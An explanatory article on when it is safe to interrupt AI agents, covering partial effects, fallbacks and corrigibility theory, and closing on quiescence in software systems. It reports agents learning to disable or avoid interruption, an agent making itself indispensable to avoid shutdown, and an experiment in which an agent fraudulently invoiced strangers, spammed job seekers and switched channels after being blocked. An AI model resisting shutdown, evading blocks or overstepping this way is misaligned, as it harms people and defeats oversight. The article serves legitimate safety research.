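# When to interrupt an AI agent in the middle of a task

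## What interrupting an agent means and how it can cause harm

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, with little direct supervision, and chooses each step as it goes. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, but they have tools as well as the ability to produce text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent by its tools, as an AI system that can run code, call outside software or message other agents.

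An AI agent works in a loop. In an agent that pays a company's invoices, for example, the model reads its instructions, decides on a first step and issues a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. The first call might fetch the unpaid invoices. The program runs the request and returns a result. The model reads the result, adjusts its plan and issues the next call, perhaps to the bank. The loop continues until the agent finishes or stops to ask a question, or until someone interrupts it.

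*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them. Reading a file or fetching a list of invoices changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo (the paper's term is idempotent). Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores exactly what was there before. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the traveller can cancel for a fee. Paying an invoice is irreversible once the payment settles, and so is deleting the only copy of some data. Software can always cut the agent's own record of the task back to an earlier point, but even a more capable agent can't undo some of its effects on the world, such as a sent email.

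Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls and judged 0.8% of them, about 8,000, to be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated tools instead of calls. Of 536 real tools that agents can use, they put 115 in the least recoverable class, which is more than half of the tools that change anything. The two figures are compatible because most of the calls agents make are harmless, but neither figure is very firm. Anthropic's classifications were made by Claude. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tool ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 matched the first draft, and 67 of the other 73 moved towards "harder to undo". The sources disagree even about a sent email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Anyone who interrupts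 an agent therefore relies on someone's judgment about which actions can be undone.

### Four kinds of interruption

An interruption is any outside intervention that stops, pauses, alters or replaces an agent before it finishes its task. It does not count as an interruption when an agent halts by itself to ask a question.

A *stop* ends all or part of an agent's work. A finance clerk who sees an invoice agent paying the wrong supplier might shut it down, or only withdraw its access to the bank and leave everything else running.

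A *pause* suspends work that the operator intends to resume. Some operators make their agents pause at intervals until a person has reviewed the work and authorised more. In a much larger pause, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in summer 2026 while it hardened its research systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records that some of the work resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed on hold.

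A *patch* changes the software the agent relies on. An engineer might install a new version of the program that connects the invoice agent to the bank while the agent is halfway through a batch of payments.

A *mode switch* moves the agent to another way of operating. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve its own actions. Turning user approvals back on in the middle of a job is a mode switch, and so is taking the wheel from a self-driving system.

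Not all engineers use the words this way. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) uses "agent interruption" only for replacing a task in progress with a revised one, as when a user tells a coding agent midway to leave a program's interface alone and change only the code behind it. In the terms above, that is a stop followed immediately by a new start, and it carries the risks of a stop.

### The half-arranged meeting

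*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), published by OpenAI, gives a hypothetical example that illustrates most of the difficulty. An agent is arranging a business meeting for five people, and someone shuts it down after it has sent two of the invitations.

Suppose a user stops an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. Two people now have the appointment in their calendars and may turn down other things to keep it, while the other three know nothing about it. The user may not know which two invitations went out, and would then have to find out before finishing the job by hand. Restarting the agent from the beginning could send those two people a second invitation for a different time. Each sent invitation is a *partial effect*, a change that an unfinished task has already made in the outside world.

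Shavit and colleagues propose that the agent should prepare for its own shutdown before it acts. Before sending the first invitation, it launches a small script. If the agent stops running, the script tells the invitees that the agent has terminated and that the meeting may not happen. The script has to run separately so that it still works after the agent stops, and its list of invitees must be updated after each invitation. Such a script is a *fallback*, meaning whatever takes over the work, or keeps things stable, after the interruption. It also covers unplanned interruptions, such as the agent crashing in an internet outage.

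The script does not withdraw the invitations. Both people have read them, and one may already have moved another appointment. The script's message is a *compensation*, a later action that makes up for an effect nobody can simply undo, as a refund makes up for a wrong charge. The message does little for the user, who still has three people to invite. The user needs a *handover*, the transfer of unfinished work to a person or another system, with the knowledge needed to continue it. Here, one line saying who has an invitation and for what time would be enough. Longer tasks need far more, and Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that fallbacks become hard to maintain as an agent's sequences of actions grow more complex. Some fallbacks might themselves need an agent to carry them out. Agents can also start other agents to do parts of the job, and the work continues if a stop misses those. Shavit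 and colleagues therefore want the original user to be able to shut them all down too.

A *safe point* is a moment when somebody can interrupt the work without leaving a harmful partial effect or a need that nobody is attending to. The moments before the first invitation and after the fifth are safe points. The moments in between are safe only if the fallback is ready, and even then an interruption is awkward. The kind of interruption also matters, since a one-minute pause after the second invitation hurts nobody.

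So a task's designers can add safe points, by preparing fallbacks or by postponing irreversible steps. An agent that first collected everyone's free times and then sent all five invitations in a single call would have almost no unsafe moments. Some agents have regular safe points built in. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely but sleep most of the time. An event wakes the agent, which does one stretch of work, saves what happened and goes back to sleep. An engineer who patches such an agent between two stretches will usually find nothing half done.

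### How interruption does harm

Partial effects do more harm when an agent is moving money than when it is editing a calendar. In November 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which rents out computing infrastructure, published an experimental set-up that lets a coding agent recover from a restart. The software saves and reuses the result of each completed step, but a step that the restart cut short can run again. Repeating a step is mostly harmless for a coding agent. But if the step was a bank transfer, and the restart came after the bank had moved the money but before the software had recorded it, the agent would pay the invoice twice.

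An interruption can also do harm when nothing is half done, if somebody depends on the agent from moment to moment. For example, a car that loses its driving software on a motorway puts its passengers in danger. The hardest case Shavit and colleagues discuss is a malfunctioning agent that is also assisting in a life-threatening emergency. The malfunction would ordinarily be reason enough to shut the agent down, but here a shutdown takes away flawed help and may put nothing in its place. They accept that it could do more harm than good, and recommend investing in graceful shutdown beforehand so that people less often have only poor options.

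Needs can also go unattended without anyone noticing. If an alert goes directly to an agent and the agent crashes, the alert may be lost, so Anthropic advises builders to write every incoming event to a durable list first. A fallback that works when one agent fails may not work when all of them fail at once. Shavit and colleagues describe a lender whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to handle the failures. If every chatbot goes down together, those employees face a hundred times their usual load and lending stops.

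An interruption can also cause harm through a poor handover, because whoever takes over may not know what the agent has done or was about to do. Handovers are routine. In about 7% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified in Claude Code, the user wanted to take the next step personally, for instance to test the program or release it. The agent's written reasoning is of little help to the person taking over, since it can run to thousands of words per action. Shavit and colleagues recommend a plain ledger of actions taken.

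### The harm of letting a faulty agent continue

An agent can also do damage when nobody interrupts it. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which the firm gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and let them run for 72 hours. They earned nothing. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Another collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. The firm voided the invoices at once, a compensating action, but could not recall the 2,797 spam messages.

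Qwen had begun by sending mass emails. After the email providers blocked it, the agent switched to sending the invoices through the payment company Stripe. Blocking only its emails was a narrow stop that left a faulty agent running, with the same goal and other tools available.

Waiting for a safe point makes sense if the harm the agent does per minute, multiplied by the minutes until that point, is less than the harm of interrupting now. For the meeting agent, this depends on why the user wants to stop it. Letting it send three more invitations does no harm if the user has merely found a better tool, but if the agent has the wrong date, each further invitation makes things worse.

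Most interruptions don't seem to be urgent. In Anthropic's data, users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had changed the requirements in 5%. These figures come from one programming tool, and people may well have more urgent reasons to interrupt an agent that moves money. The person deciding rarely knows precisely how much harm would come from interrupting the agent or from letting it continue.

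### Why undoing it afterwards is not enough

A *rollback* returns a system to an earlier state or to an earlier version of its software. Rolling back an agent after an interruption can restore the agent itself, but not everything it changed elsewhere. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists payment systems, mailboxes and remote services among the things that such a rollback does not restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the long-running agents it covered, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

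Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring something exactly: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed version or acted on it. Their experiments with files show that restoring even a perfect copy can do damage. If an agent edits a document, a colleague later adds a paragraph, and somebody then restores the copy from before the agent's edit, the colleague's paragraph is lost. A procedure that merged the versions kept the paragraph when the two edits were in separate places, and left the conflict for a person to settle when they overlapped.

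*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) presents a system that logs every tool call and, when something fails, automatically looks up an action to compensate for each one. If it finds no matching action, it assumes that the tool had no side effects. This is risky because a missing match could equally mean that the effect can't be repaired.

Operators can limit the damage from a bad patch with a *staged rollout*, in which they patch a few systems first and the rest only if those do well. The lender would patch a handful of its chatbots, and if the patch broke them, its few employees could still cope.

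### Longer work, fewer people watching

All of this mattered less when agents worked for a minute at a time while someone watched. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code still lasts only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. People also run many agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that by June the heaviest 1% of users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, the equivalent of two or three agents working around the clock. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight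 hours.

The user is the obvious person to decide when to interrupt an agent, but may be asleep or unwilling to step in. Shavit and colleagues therefore want others to be able to stop it too: the company that deployed it and the owner of the chips or data centre it runs on. US lawmakers have also proposed kill-switch laws for AI. But people further removed from the user are likely to know less about the task. A data-centre operator can cut the power in seconds without knowing whether the agent has sent two invitations or five. The agent has the best record of where the task stands, yet Shavit and colleagues hold that it should not be able to obstruct its own shutdown. They leave open whether any emergency would justify an exception. When is it safe to interrupt an agent, and who should decide?

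## Theory of agents that accept interruption

Theorists have mostly studied whether an agent will let people interrupt it at all, which is a narrower question than when to interrupt it. An agent would achieve less of almost any goal if it were switched off, so a capable agent may have a reason to prevent that. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigible* for an agent that tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. Choosing when to interrupt an agent is useful only if it is corrigible enough to stop. But most of the theory offers guarantees about the agent's incentives, not about the state of the world after it stops. An agent can obey a stop command perfectly and still leave only two of five invitations sent.

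### How an agent learns to avoid interruption

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for each step of sorting boxes indoors and 1 for each step of carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for a step of outdoor work to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers did not want this and consider the shutdowns separate from the task, but the learning algorithm treats them as part of it.

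Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in the world. Their model has three parts. A trigger, I, determines from the history so far whether to interrupt, for instance because a person has sent a signal. An interruption policy, πINT, determines what the agent does meanwhile, such as backing away from a cliff or freezing. The third part, θ, is the probability that the agent follows the interruption policy once the trigger has fired. If π is the agent's own policy and h the history, the agent takes action a with probability

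θ · I(h) · πINT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h).

The value of θ starts below 1 and rises towards it, so the agent sometimes ignores the button. This is because these algorithms are only sure to find the best behaviour if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and an agent that people always interrupt near some place will never learn what is there. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove to work is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts the steps and c is any positive number up to 1. With c = 1, an agent that has taken a million steps still ignores about one press in 14. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. Ignoring presses seems tolerable in a simulator, but much less so for a machine working near people.

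They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, for any trigger and any interruption policy, at least one such schedule lets the agent's own policy become as good as the best policy for a world where nobody will interrupt the agent again.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, which is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of what comes next:

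- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), using the best action available in the next state s′.
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), using the action a′ that the agent actually takes there.

Sarsa and Q-learning both estimate the future reward from an action, using a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. When a person forces the agent's next action, Sarsa includes the consequences of that action in its estimate. Q-learning doesn't, because it bases its estimate on the action it currently rates best, whatever the agent does next.

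The proof that Sarsa fails uses an example with two states and γ = 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 a step, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Or it can take a route through the second state and earn 1 a step, which is worth 2 without interruptions. But an interruption in the second state forces an action that earns nothing. If θ is at least one half, the route is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to take the route. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, it updates its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

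"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) also proves a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great intelligence does not by itself rule the property out. The paper leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can be made safely interruptible. This gap matters more now than in 2016 because developers mostly use such methods when they apply reinforcement learning to language models. However, a deployed language model usually doesn't learn while it works, so a stop can change its later behaviour only if the developer trains on the record afterwards.

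Because the definition covers "any" interruption policy, the guarantee holds equally for one that parks a car and one that cuts the engine in the fast lane. It concerns what the agent learns from interruptions, not how they affect anybody else. Orseau and Armstrong end with a case their model does not cover, in which people interrupt the agent every night at 2am or give it notice. They would then want the agent to arrange its current tasks so that the interruption does as little damage as possible, which they write "may require a completely different solution". An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prepare, so it would never launch the script that warns people about a half-arranged meeting unless it were separately rewarded for such things.

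### Agents that learn from each other's interruptions

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi et al., 2017) shows that safe interruptibility can fail when several agents learn together, even if each agent would have it alone. In its example, two self-driving cars follow each other on a narrow road, earning reward for speed and a penalty for driving too close. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never does. Adam is afraid to brake when Bob's car is very close, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, because the small penalty reduces its reward less than driving slowly would. The cars have thus learned to take away Adam's safe points, described earlier. He can still brake if he sees snow on the road, but not without risking a collision.

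With several learners, there may be no single best policy for each to approach, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the definition with two requirements. Interruptions must leave the agents free to explore everything, and the probabilities of the next update, given the current estimates, the state and the learner's own action, must not depend on θ. Ordinary Q-learning meets this standard when agents can see everybody's actions, but not when they see only their own.

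The counterexample is a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent has come to favour 1, and interruptions also force it to play 1. If the first agent plays 0, it earns a reward only when the second picks 0 at random and is not interrupted. The probability of this is (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the rate at which the second agent chooses at random and θ is the probability that it is interrupted. The first agent's estimate of the value of playing 0 therefore depends on how often people interrupt the second agent, and the first agent cannot identify the cause.

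El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling each agent after every step whether any agent was interrupted. If one was, they all discard the step. Discarding data can also mislead an agent. For example, if it drops every record that ends in one place, that place will seem unreachable. The researchers prove that this doesn't happen in their model, because whether an interruption occurs does not depend on how the step turns out. That assumption would fail if people interrupted an agent because a step was going badly.

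### A test in a small simulated warehouse

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two learning algorithms in a small grid representing a warehouse. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one point per step. Its route went through a corridor with an interruption square, which half the time held the agent in place until the episode ended. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps. A button disabled the interruption, but reaching it took a detour.

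A2C, an algorithm that learns from its own current behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, as the theory predicts. Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm for a million steps in 20 separate runs and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow's good result also depended on changing their program so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed.

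This is decent evidence for the theory's prediction about learning, but little evidence about whether the interruptions were any good. The score counted only episodes without an interruption, so nothing that happened after an interruption could affect it. The stated reason for interrupting was to keep the robot from hitting other warehouse workers, but the simulation contained no workers, so stopping the robot could neither prevent nor cause harm.

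### The off-switch game

The agents so far are at best indifferent to interruption. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which an agent would want a person to be able to stop it. In the game, a robot has one possible action, and it wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can disable its off switch and act immediately, shut itself down, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, and being off is worth 0.

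Suppose an invoice agent has a payment ready. It gives an 80% chance that the payment is right and worth +10 to the company, and a 20% chance that it would go to the wrong supplier, worth −30. Paying at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Shutting down is worth 0. Asking is worth 8, because the human allows the good payment and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of asking over the next best choice as

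Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) },

which here is the smaller of 8 and 6. With a human who always chooses correctly, Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

But if the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 8(1 − e) − 6e, which is better than paying at once only if e is below about 43%. This threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent sees only a 1% chance that the payment is wrong, asking is worthwhile only if e is below about 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool by itself. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

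For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general rule:

Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction).

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as it gets better, and a correction is any answer that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to ask when it is unsure and the human has good judgment, and more reason to go ahead without asking when it is confident and the human often corrects it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain, because a robot that is too unsure of everything does little useful work.

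The game gives the off state a value of 0. This is mathematically harmless, since U then measures how much better it is to act than to stop, but it hides cases in which both are bad. If acting is worth −10 and stopping −50, U is +40, so the human allows the action and nothing in the model shows that anyone has been hurt.

### When the human knows too little

A second assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it. In their main example a person wants to delete some files and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has ready is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running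 it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the same replies from her raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even an assistant that shares her goals exactly, and assumes she reasons perfectly, will sometimes act without asking her.

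Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that the assistant never needs to ask if it knows everything she knows. Between those extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling her the full version number instead of just its first digit has this effect, even though it raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send more messages can also reduce asking. An assistant that can pass on everything it has seen can always defer without loss, but in one constructed game, adding a single message to a limited vocabulary takes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

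Their model also lets the value of stopping vary with the situation, although the worked examples keep it at 0. This means it can represent the problem of timing. Suppose an operator finds that an agent is making faulty payments. Letting it continue is worth −10. Stopping it is worth 0 between two payments and −50 during one, and half the time the agent is in the middle of a payment. An operator who can't tell when that is expects −25 from stopping the agent, and so lets it continue. An operator who can tell stops it only between payments, which raises the average to −5.

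It seems safer to leave the decision with the operator and give them the agent's information, ideally through a record of actions that the agent can't edit. By the theorem, the agent could make the decision equally well in this case, since it knows everything the operator knows. But the theorem assumes that the agent and the human want the same thing, which may not hold here because the operator is interrupting an agent that is going wrong.

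A real operator would probably wait a few seconds for the current payment to finish, but the game doesn't include that option. It lasts a single round, and asking the human takes no time and carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues list these as assumptions to relax, and they credit earlier work by Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original game's main results depend on asking carrying no penalty. When an agent controls a vehicle or a live database, the wait for an answer can be the biggest drawback of asking.

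### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the effect of the stop part of the definition. In their model the agent first acts. The human sees some of what has happened and either requests a shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't (H = 1). The agent responds, and the system then either shuts down (S = 0) or carries on. Shutdown includes any other agents it has started. U is the human's utility at the end, with 0 as a neutral level, and U₀ is what U would be if the system shut down. They set three conditions:

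- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If anyone requests a shutdown, the system certainly shuts down. The "do" extends this to requests that the human would not in fact have made.
- *Vigilance*: if E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], then H = 0, where x is everything the human can observe. Whenever the human should expect continuing to be worse than stopping, the human requests a stop. The agent has to ensure this, for instance by not hiding its plans.
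- *Caution*: E[U₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down does not leave the human below the neutral level.

Together these guarantee that the agent is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. When the human should expect continuing to be worse than U₀, a vigilant human requests a shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets U₀. In all other cases, either the human requests a shutdown anyway and gets U₀, or the agent continues and the expected outcome is at least as good as U₀. E[U] is therefore at least E[U₀], and caution ensures that E[U₀] is at least 0.

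The last step fails without caution. Suppose an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database and is corrupting some of them as it goes. Letting it finish is worth −10, the cost of the repairs. Stopping it now is worth −50, because neither database is complete and the company can't serve anyone. Since finishing is better than stopping, a vigilant human doesn't have to request a stop. The agent would have obeyed a request, so the first two conditions both hold, but the company still ends up at −10, which is below neutral. If the human requests a stop anyway, which vigilance permits, the company ends up at −50.

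This agent fails the caution requirement because −50 is less than 0. A cautious agent would have kept the old database running until the new one was complete. Stopping halfway would then have been worth about 0, the human would have stopped it, and the company would have lost little. The requirement therefore constrains what the agent does well before any attempt to shut it down. Carey and Everitt include it because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

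They also show that a definition can easily miss this. An agent is *non-obstructive*, roughly, if the human does at least as well with it running as with it shut down, even after changing their mind about what they want. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the change of mind doesn't make the human less vigilant. This test compares running the agent only with shutting it down, and the database agent can pass it because it has made shutdown worse (−50) than letting it run (−10).

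### How much caution guarantees

Caution is an average over everything that might happen under the agent's policy, so stopping a cautious agent can still do harm in some cases. If stopping is worth +10 in nine cases out of ten and −50 in the tenth, the average is 9 − 5 = +4 and the agent counts as cautious. U₀ also includes whatever good the agent did earlier. An agent that has already done work worth +60 could leave a mess worth −50 when stopped, and the total would still be +10.

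Carey and Everitt say in a footnote that one can define a separate shutdown problem for each time step, with all earlier decisions as the agent's first move. The agent arranging a meeting would then be tested after every invitation, and it would fail after the second if a half-arranged meeting is worse than none and no fallback is ready. This detects bad moments to interrupt that come at a predictable step, but not ones that come at random, because each test still averages over everything that could have happened by then. A stricter rule would require E[U₀ | x] ≥ 0 at each step, given what someone can observe at that moment. That is much closer to the idea of a safe point, but Carey and Everitt don't impose it, and their theorem doesn't need it.

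Vigilance requires the human to ask for a stop when one is needed, but doesn't require them to hold back when a stop would do harm. Someone who always asks for a stop is therefore perfectly vigilant. This means the conditions don't help a person decide when not to interrupt a task such as a database migration.

It is also unclear how to build a cautious agent. Carey and Everitt examine an older method called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for a shutdown so that it neither gains nor loses by one. Such an agent doesn't prepare for shutdown, and may start other agents that nobody can stop. Under causal indifference, the agent plans for both the case where shutdown is requested and the case where it isn't, but ignores its own influence on which occurs. This agent does prepare, which is roughly what Orseau and Armstrong wanted for scheduled interruptions. But in Carey and Everitt's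 result, the shutdown part of its objective only penalises failing to shut down, so a tidy shutdown scores the same as a messy one. For both methods, Carey and Everitt assume caution rather than derive it.

Their own algorithm does guarantee caution, because it imposes all three conditions as constraints. But it needs to know the human's true utility, and with that knowledge one could build an agent that simply does what the human wants. As a substitute, they suggest training agents to prefer small or reversible effects. They add that switching off a system that controls an electricity network could itself be dangerous, and that a shutdown should ideally return control responsibly to the user. None of their three conditions requires such a handover.

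### The cost of stopping in later work

Later papers on corrigibility vary in how much they account for the harm that stopping can cause. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that reliably shuts down in testing will still do so in a slightly different setting. They describe shutdown as reaching one of a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave, and a designer can choose to count a shutdown as safe only if it is harmless. The agent may take some time to get there, and may even resist for a while. They prove that if all near-optimal agents reach a safe state in fewer than N steps on average, they need fewer than N + 1 on average in a sufficiently similar setting. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that only resembles a safe one. The framework can represent an agent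 that finishes its current payment before stopping, but because it doesn't require the agent to obey at once, it could also allow stalling.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It proves that no single reward can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across the whole class of problems it considers, and it proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. In its impossibility proof, switching off leads to an empty state with a reward of 0 forever, so a stop in the middle of a bank transfer leads to the same state and reward as a stop before it. The strict ordering helps by preventing the agent from using unfinished work as a reason to resist a shutdown. But if the harm of an unfinished transfer counts only as part of the task, the agent can't weigh that harm against the stop.

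*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) criticises the off-switch game for assuming an agent that already tries to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. The paper lists Carey and Everitt's requirement that shutdown cause no harm among earlier proposals, but it sets out to meet different criteria: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, passes the property on to any agents it creates, and otherwise pursues its goal.

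*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) comes closest to addressing the question of timing. It requires shutdown only in specified circumstances, C, because different circumstances may call for different behaviour. It also drops the usual ban on causing a shutdown request, so that an agent about to do something catastrophic may encourage people to stop it. Designers could use C to exempt the middle of a bank transfer, or to require a fallback before a vehicle's software shuts down. If the list of exceptions were too generous, an agent could nearly always find one that applied. Designers would also need a test for when a task can safely stop. One such test from software engineering is quiescence, which means that a component has no unfinished exchange with any other and none can begin.

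## Theory of when a running system can be stopped or changed

Long before AI agents existed, engineers had to work out when a running program could safely be stopped, because a bank or telephone exchange can't close whenever one of its programs needs a repair. Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee published the classic answer, quiescence, in 1990. It concerns the work that passes between parts of a system, so it applies to groups of AI agents as well as ordinary programs.

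### Quiescence and the order of stopping

Kramer and Magee describe a system as a set of components that start transactions on one another. A transaction here is an exchange between two components that always finishes, and the component that started it can tell when it has. They distinguish two states:

- A component is *passive* if it has no unfinished transaction of its own and will not start another. It still answers requests, and may call on other components if it needs them for the answer.
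- A component is *quiescent* if it is passive, is not serving anyone else's transaction, and no other component has started or will start a transaction that needs it.

An engineer can safely replace a component once it is quiescent. A component can make itself passive by not starting new work, but it needs other components' cooperation to become quiescent, because they may still send it requests, and refusing those would leave their transactions unfinished. Every component that can send it requests, directly or through intermediaries, therefore has to become passive first.

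Suppose a purchasing agent, A, asks an invoice agent, B, to settle a bill. B checks the bill and asks a payment agent, C, to pay it. C confirms to B, and B confirms to A. B also makes some regular payments on its own schedule. An engineer wants to patch C.

Only B sends requests to C, either because A has sent B a bill or because a regular payment is due. So A has to stop first. It starts no new jobs, while B and C keep working until they have finished the jobs A has already sent. After that, the only requests still reaching C are B's regular payments. B then holds back new payments and finishes any that are open. Nothing can reach C now, so the engineer can replace it. The agents stop in the order A, B, C, starting with the one that hands out the work. They restart in the order C, B, A, so that no agent sends a request to one that isn't running yet.

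If the engineer stopped C first, B would be left waiting for C's confirmation, and A would be left waiting for B. If the engineer had also decided to leave C off until B was idle, the wait would never end, which is called a deadlock. The engineer can still announce the patch to all three agents at once, because a passive agent keeps answering requests. The agents only have to follow the order when they stop answering.

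To replace B, A and B would have to become passive, but C could carry on with other work. If C can also send questions back to A, the chain becomes a loop, and all three have to become passive whichever one the engineer wants to replace. Groups of AI agents that can all message each other have the same problem on a larger scale.

The same ordering problem arises inside a single program that does many things at once. A database may use some threads (strands of work) to listen for new connections and others to carry out requests. *The Case for DBMS Live Patching* (2024) presents a method that makes threads quiescent in an order set by these roles. In experiments, the method produced no deadlocks and successfully applied real patches to MariaDB and Redis, two widely used databases.

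Waiting for quiescence is safe but slow. If A's jobs take an hour, the engineer may have to wait an hour to patch C, even if C spends only ten seconds on each payment and is idle for most of that time. *Change Is the Only Constant* (Sokolowski, Weisenburger and Salvaneschi, 2022) simulated 106 realistic business processes over two weeks, with a new run of each process starting about every 66 seconds. On average, components were quiescent for only about 37 of the 336 hours.

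### Tranquillity and version consistency

Yves Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, *tranquillity*, in 2007. It allows an engineer to replace a component in the middle of a larger job if the component has not begun its part or has finished it. More exactly, a component is tranquil if it is passive, it is not handling a request, and none of its immediate neighbours is in the middle of a transaction in which the component has already taken part and might take part again.

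In the chain of agents, C is tranquil while B is still checking a bill and once C has confirmed the payment, but not between two instalments of the same payment. A and B can keep working during the swap, apart from any request that has to wait, and the engineer may wait seconds instead of an hour.

But tranquillity may never occur if C always has one payment in instalments open when the next begins. It can also end as soon as it occurs if B sends another request, so the engineer has to hold requests back during the swap. Holding them back earlier, to bring tranquillity about, can deadlock the system. When Sokolowski and colleagues tried this in their simulation, 47.2% of the runs deadlocked.

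A worse problem is that two parts of the same job may use different versions. Suppose A looks up a supplier in a directory, gets the number 117 and passes it to B, which looks up the bank details for 117 in the same directory. Between the two lookups, A has no further use for the directory and B hasn't started using it, so the directory is tranquil. If an engineer installs a version then that numbers suppliers differently, B pays the wrong supplier and nothing reports an error. Updating a tranquil component is safe only if what happens inside one component's exchanges never affects another's, and Sokolowski and colleagues doubt that this is generally true of business processes.

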